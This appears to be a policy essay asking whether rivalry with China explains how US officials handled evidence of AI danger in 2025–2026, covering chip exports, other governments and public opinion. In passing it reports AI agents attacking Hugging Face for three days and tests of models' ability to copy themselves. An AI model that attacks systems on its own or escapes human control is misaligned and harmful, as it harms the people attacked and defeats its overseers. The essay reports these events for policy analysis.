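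The lead may also help America's enemies before anyone builds superintelligence. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic reported that people based in China, Russia and Iran, among others, had used Claude for hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud. It described five cases that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Google had found hackers linked to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran using Gemini. Abiri argues that because AI spreads in this way, deregulation gives rivals the capabilities it was supposed to deny them. The stronger domestic rules he proposes would help with misuse of American models, but not of free Chinese models that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3.

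Defenders of the race argument have good answers to some of this. One is that a lead would let the United States set the terms on which the world uses AI. Trump's AI Action Plan states that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes that passage to criticize it. The article also quotes Vance's fear that an American pause could leave people "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." and a warning from Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, that a country behind on AI would fall behind in everything. CAISI's tests give some support to the fear about Chinese systems. When its staff asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in Chinese, the answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English.

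This is a reason to want foreigners to use American AI, which is different from being eight months ahead. Most businesses do not need the best model, and many will choose a cheap one they can run themselves. Chinese companies are good at making those. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. A rule that delayed the most powerful American models by a month would hardly affect this competition, but a publicized disaster with an American model might affect it a lot.

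Defenders also say that promises of restraint are hard to verify, and critics largely agree. Rendall and colleagues call verification a key issue for any agreement to limit superintelligence, as is whether governments would accept the necessary inspections. They expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware, which would be much harder to monitor than a few large data centers. An official who remembers the Soviet germ-weapons program would not be satisfied with a treaty that relies on trust. But verification is needed only for an agreement with China, and the United States could require its own companies to test their models without one. Rendall and colleagues also suggest that the two countries do joint research on controlling AI, which might succeed even if they can agree on nothing else. Whoever built superintelligence first would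 then be more likely to know how to control it, and neither side would have to trust the other to slow down.

The remaining reply is that a small lag could become a decisive one if AI starts doing most of the work of improving AI. Suppose this makes progress five times as fast, and the United States gets there six months before China. In those six months, the United States makes as much progress as it used to make in thirty. When China reaches the same point, it is still six months behind, but the difference in ability between the two countries' best systems is five times as large, and it grows further if progress keeps speeding up. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the race story is largely a fiction, but Amadori and colleagues note that he considers such a change plausible at some point. Neither the British estimate nor CAISI's can rule it out, because both describe a period in which people still did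 most of the research.

This speedup is the most serious reason to care about a lead of a few months, but it also makes losing control more harmful. During those six months, the leading developer would have to check systems that were improving five times faster, with no more time than it has now. It would have to find any mistake before the next generation of models arrived. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were at work for three days.

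## Whether rivalry explains the record

Trump cited China when he refused to slow AI down, but the reason a politician gives is not always the cause of his decision. A president who disliked regulation, trusted the chipmakers or doubted the evidence might have refused even if China had no AI industry. He could have used the race argument only because it persuades people.

If rivalry makes officials resist evidence of danger, a longer lead or an agreement with Beijing should make them more willing to consider it. If they would resist it anyway, either change would only lead them to use a different argument.

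### Four explanations

Supporters of the race argument can say that rivalry is the real cause of the record and a good reason for it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that AI could greatly increase a state's power, and that the United States and China are investing in it for that reason. An official who believes this has reason to resist anything that slows his own country, whatever he thinks about regulation in general.

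He may also dislike regulation. Republicans have campaigned against federal rules on business for decades, and many would oppose safety rules for AI much as they oppose emissions limits for power plants.

Many critics blame industry rather than rivalry. The AI Now Institute, the research group where Khlaaf and Myers West work, calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it helps them win government patronage. It has also found companies using the argument against antitrust and privacy rules, which have little to do with catastrophic danger. In an essay against safety regulation quoted by Transformer, Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win global dominance.

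The evidence may instead be too weak to act on. Bengio's experts disagreed about loss of control, and a careful official might wait for better tests without considering China.

| If the main cause is | Officials would | They would be unlikely to |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Resist evidence when acting on it would cost some of the lead, whichever party governs | Sell the rival what it needs to catch up |
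| Dislike of regulation | Oppose binding rules even where the lead is not at stake | Use the state's power against AI companies in other ways |
| Industry influence | Act on evidence when the companies want action | Refuse what the companies ask for |
| Uncertainty | Accept dangers that testers can measure well, and pay for better tests of the others | Call a danger impossible |

Several of these can be true at once, and officials in the same government may have different motives.

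### Two administrations, one rival

Having China as a rival can't explain why Biden's and Trump's officials treated evidence of AI danger differently, since both faced the same rival. Biden's officials listed models that evade human control as a danger in their 2023 order, and they published test results that embarrassed an American company. Trump's officials left that danger off the testing center's list of duties and later stopped the center from publishing.

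The comparison between the Biden and Trump administrations is imperfect. China looked closer to catching up after DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office, so his officials had more reason to fear losing. They also received much stronger evidence of danger in 2026 than Biden's officials ever had, which should have made them readier to act. No public record shows either administration choosing between acting on a finding of danger and keeping several months of lead. The comparison therefore favors dislike of regulation over rivalry as the explanation, but only for measures that would have given up little of the lead.

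Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, collected 25 texts from American government bodies, scientific groups, independent experts and the press. They marked passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared. They distinguished two kinds of language that treat AI as a security matter: threat-based language, which names an enemy and justifies exceptional measures, and risk-based language, which describes conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions.

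Biden's order was mostly risk-based. "Regulation" made up 20.3% of its codings and "militarization" 1.6%. In the 2019 interim report of Eric Schmidt's commission on AI and national security, "regulation" made up 3.3% and "militarization" 10.7%, and the commission mentioned China 696 times.

The threat-based texts came mostly from Trump's first term and the risk-based ones from Biden's. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the effect of the administration inconclusive, partly because an order Trump signed in 2020 on AI in federal agencies reads more like a risk-based text. They think the type of institution also matters, since a commission on national security will write about adversaries whoever is president. The subject of a text matters too. Their highest count for "militarization", 43.7%, comes from a Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security, where the topic is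 hard to avoid. These counts measure how officials talk about AI, not how they respond to test results.

The rhetoric may also exaggerate the change between administrations. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the two administrations have more in common in substance than their style suggests. Both relied on voluntary testing, and neither required developers to get permission before releasing a model. They differed most over which dangers to count and what to tell the public.

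### Hacking and loss of control

In April 2026 the Treasury acted on Anthropic's evidence about hacking the day it came out. In September Trump called the warnings about AI escaping control a hoax. The administration, its rival and its general attitude to regulation were the same in both months, so the kind of danger must account for some of the difference.

Rivalry can explain part of the record. Foreign enemies hack, and fixing software doesn't shrink the lead over China. A model that attacks on its own initiative has no foreign sponsor, and Amodei proposed slower development as the remedy, which could shrink the lead. Uncertainty can also explain part of the record. Testers can count how many known flaws a model exploits, but they have no agreed way to measure whether an agent will disobey.

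Uncertainty explains well what officials did in 2025, when most of the evidence about loss of control came from invented scenarios. It explains less of what they did after July 2026, when agents attacked a real company. Officials who had been waiting for better evidence should have acted then, and some did. The companies' accord with Trump covered unintended hacking, and the Super Intelligence Force asked for a study of whether developers can control their models. But Trump said in September that the dangers would not happen, which is not what someone who was merely unsure would say. An uncertain government would also have reason to fund more tests, but this one left its testing center short of money and without a permanent director.

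Neither explanation easily accounts for how the government treated biological weapons. Foreign enemies might use them, developers had tested for the danger for years, and Lutnick had put it on his list. Yet Trump's executive order of June 2026 set its threshold by hacking ability alone. The most likely reason is that officials wrote the order in response to Mythos.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use biological weapons to argue that national security can be a useful frame. A government that makes developers limit what their models know about dangerous biology also protects people in other countries, even if it only means to protect its own citizens. They suggest that such measures might lead to international ones, as when governments gave up biological weapons for their own reasons before negotiating a treaty. In their view, the effects of securitization depend less on whom a government wants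 to protect than on how it describes the threat and which measures it chooses. The American response to Mythos fits this view. Treating AI as a security matter led officials to respond quickly to hacking, but it did not push them in the same way to address a danger that can arise without an enemy.

### Selling chips to the rival

A shortage of advanced chips holds Chinese developers back, so an official who feared China above all should have been strictest about chip exports. Trump's record on them is mixed. In April 2025 his officials blocked sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China. They reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

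Trump went further on 8 December 2025, a few weeks after meeting Xi, and said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. Three days later he signed his order against state AI laws, which he justified by the race with China.

The Commerce Department's rule followed on 15 January 2026, within a week of Hegseth's strategy telling commanders that "speed wins". Until then the department had presumed that it would refuse a license for such chips. It now judged each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

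- Sales could not reduce the supply of chips to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers.
- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- The chips, which Nvidia has made in Taiwan, faced a 25% tariff when they entered the United States on their way to China.

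Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Deliveries were negligible in July, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). But in the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation. It did not say how many were H200s. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would buy about 80,000 chips, somewhat fewer than the 100,000 comparable chips xAI installed in its first large data center in 2024.

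Another 600,000 or so chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, had withheld approval for large imports. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors, without giving a reason, that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China.

Beijing therefore did more than Washington to limit sales. What American officials were willing to sell is better evidence of their motives than what was actually sold.

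Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the controlled sales, saying they "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Lutnick had said in July 2025, when the H20 sales resumed, that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Jensen Huang argued that shutting American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. The H200 was also two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, and Trump never let the company sell China its stronger Blackwell line, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing's reluctance gives the defense some support, because a government that turns away chips it needs must think that depending on American ones would harm it.

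But Kessler and Lutnick were describing a competition for customers. Officials who oppose safety rules usually describe a competition to build the most capable AI, in which a few months might be decisive. Holding a new model back for a month of testing would do little harm in a competition for customers, and in a competition over capability it could do less harm than selling China hundreds of thousands of chips. An official could support the chip sales and still oppose the delay if he believed the chips would hardly help China, but that is hard to believe when Chinese companies were short of computing power.

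### Which companies have influence

Industry influence explains the chip sales better than rivalry does. Huang lobbied for months before the January rule. Phenomenal World (2025) had already argued that American technology companies were looking abroad because export controls had become as profitable for business as they could be.

Huang's influence had limits. The administration did not let him sell Blackwell chips to China, and on 16 November 2026 it increased scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and restricted sales to foreign data centers that planned to rent computing power to Chinese companies. Huang had left Nvidia the week before amid a personal scandal. Some of the industry's apparent influence may have come from his personal relationship with Trump.

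The industry is also divided. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support for pacing AI development, and Trump sided with Huang. An explanation that names the influential company only after the decision, such as that the chip seller won and the model developers lost, can account for any decision.

Khlaaf and Myers West claim more specifically that AI companies and safety organizations have taken over a choice that belongs to the public. They start from the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr's distinction between risk tolerance, which is how much risk a society will bear, and a risk threshold, which is the level above which somebody has to act. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risks and society's representatives should decide how much is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the companies now do both.

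The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits this poorly. Hegseth, a cabinet secretary, told commanders to accept "imperfect alignment", while Anthropic insisted on the stricter limit. Starr's principle partly supports the Pentagon, which argued that elected leaders should make such decisions. But Starr also wanted the public's values to shape those decisions, and Hegseth set his rule for the whole military without asking Congress.

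### Britain, Europe and China

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. He said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and he gave it a new team to study criminal uses of AI such as fraud and child abuse images.

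The new name resembles the one Lutnick announced four months later, but the British institute kept studying loss of control. In a December 2025 report on trends, it showed that the best models' success rate on tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Success in these controlled tests does not mean that a model could escape in practice. In 2026 the institute published its assessment of Mythos's hacking and, with CAISI, its results on Kimi K3.

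British officials thus treated AI as a security matter without withholding evidence or dropping the danger that involves no foreign enemy. The security label alone can't have caused the United States to narrow its focus. But Britain has less at stake. None of the leading developers is British, so the government risks little when it publishes an embarrassing result about an American model. Although it publishes evidence, it has repeatedly put off the law it promised in 2024 on the most powerful models.

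The European Union loosened its rules mainly for commercial reasons. Its AI Act was to impose duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed waiting until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, and the EU has since adopted a delay. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and it presented the delay as part of a plan to cut costs and make European business more competitive. Dozens of large companies had asked for a pause in the summer of 2025.

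Europeans do worry about falling behind. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness, which influenced the Commission, compares Europe's economy with those of China and the United States. But competing economically with countries that include a military ally differs from fearing that a hostile power will win a decisive weapon. The European case shows that a government can relax AI rules without that fear, so the American government might have done the same. The EU did keep its duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. Its code of practice for these developers names loss of control as one of four risks they must assess.

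China is the best case against the idea that rivalry alone makes governments avoid regulation, because it is in the same rivalry. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the Chinese rules "far more burdensome" for companies than anything in either version of Trump's June order. Although those rules exist largely to control speech, they show that a government can fear falling behind and still make companies wait for approval.

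### How little the comparisons can separate

These cases are too few to settle the question, partly because most of what officials did fits several explanations. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an official moved by rivalry would leave loss of control off a list of dangers 80% of the time, and one moved by dislike of regulation 70% of the time. Someone who began by thinking the two motives equally likely, and then saw the danger left off, should raise her estimate that rivalry was the motive only from 50% to 53%.

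The chip sales are more informative. If an official moved by rivalry would approve them 20% of the time and one moved by industry 80% of the time, the same person should end up 80% confident that industry was the motive. But if she finds Kessler's defense convincing, she might raise the 20% to 60%, and she would then be only 57% confident.

Rivalry can also combine with other motives. A person who dislikes regulation has a reason to believe alarming reports about China, and a company that wants fewer rules has a reason to pay for them. So rivalry might matter a great deal but not be enough to explain the record alone. Sears's theory, in which fear of the rival displaces fear for humanity, could explain why great powers fail to agree but not why one administration stopped publishing test reports.

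Dislike of regulation also has to be defined more narrowly to explain the record. Trump's administration has intervened directly in companies' business, threatening Anthropic with a wartime production law, labeling it a supply chain risk, barring foreigners from its models and taking a share of Nvidia's Chinese sales. It has mainly avoided binding safety rules, though its AI Action Plan called for enforced screening of synthetic DNA orders.

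The most useful evidence about the decisions of 2026 is still not public, as the Atomic Energy Commission's minutes once were not. The available sources are speeches, published orders and accounts from anonymous officials who had their own disputes to win. The comparison that would help most is with an American administration that received the same evidence of AI danger without facing a rival, and there has been no such administration.

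### What the public thinks about the race

Securitization needs an audience's acceptance, and most Americans have not accepted that the race with China should come first. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026 with a margin of error of 2.9 points. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

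Many Americans do care about the rivalry. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 43% called it extremely or very important that the United States lead in AI, and 22% called it not too important or not at all important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion broadly matches the White House's description of AI as a race. Pew also found that 36% of Americans think China is ahead and only 12% think the United States is, although CAISI's measurements put the United States ahead. If fear of losing were enough to make people want faster AI development, a public this mistaken about the lead should strongly favor it.

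When pollsters make people choose, most choose caution:

- TIME reported a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China.
- Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.
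- Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, found that a majority of 2,702 registered voters wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. An earlier survey by the same firm found that a majority also wanted to keep the lead.

All of these questions force people to choose between being careful and being first, even if they think the country can be both, and "careful" is an attractive word. Because everyone heard the mention of China, the questions also can't show how much it changed anyone's answer. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, interprets its own survey differently. It concludes that the threat of Chinese leadership "can soften support" for restrictions, but acknowledges that rapid development remains a minority position.

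An experiment could settle this. Researchers would ask a random half of a sample whether the government should require safety tests before a model's release, and ask the other half the same question after a warning that China might get ahead. With 1,000 people in each half, they would usually detect a drop in support of about six percentage points. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

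The most relevant experiment, from 2018, is reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Researchers gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different messages about competition with China, then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China. The messages did little to change people's preferences, except that one about the risks of an arms race lowered agreement that the country should invest more in military AI by 27%. The experiment did not test support for safety rules, and it took place years before ChatGPT.

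*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a more recent conjoint experiment in seven countries, including the United States, Britain and China. Participants judged invented policies whose features varied at random, which let researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. On average, people preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. The experiment did not test how the presence of a rival affects these preferences.

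The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation showed 1,202 adults from online panels the strongest arguments for and against regulating AI that makes important decisions. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, such as the argument that caution would hurt innovation. Even so, 79% then favored requiring such programs to pass a government test before use.

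The same survey included an argument close to the race argument when it asked about a treaty to ban weapons that choose their own targets. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including one that limits on the United States could give its enemies the upper hand. In the end, 74% supported the treaty, down from 81% in 2024. Many people evidently found the argument convincing but still decided that the danger mattered more. The survey had no control group, so it can't show how much the arguments reduced support.

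Some people who accept the race argument support a binding international agreement, which Trump has rejected. When Engagious tested messages about AI on the public (*AI message testing August 2026*, 2026), some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China to do the same. Most of those men supported such an agreement.
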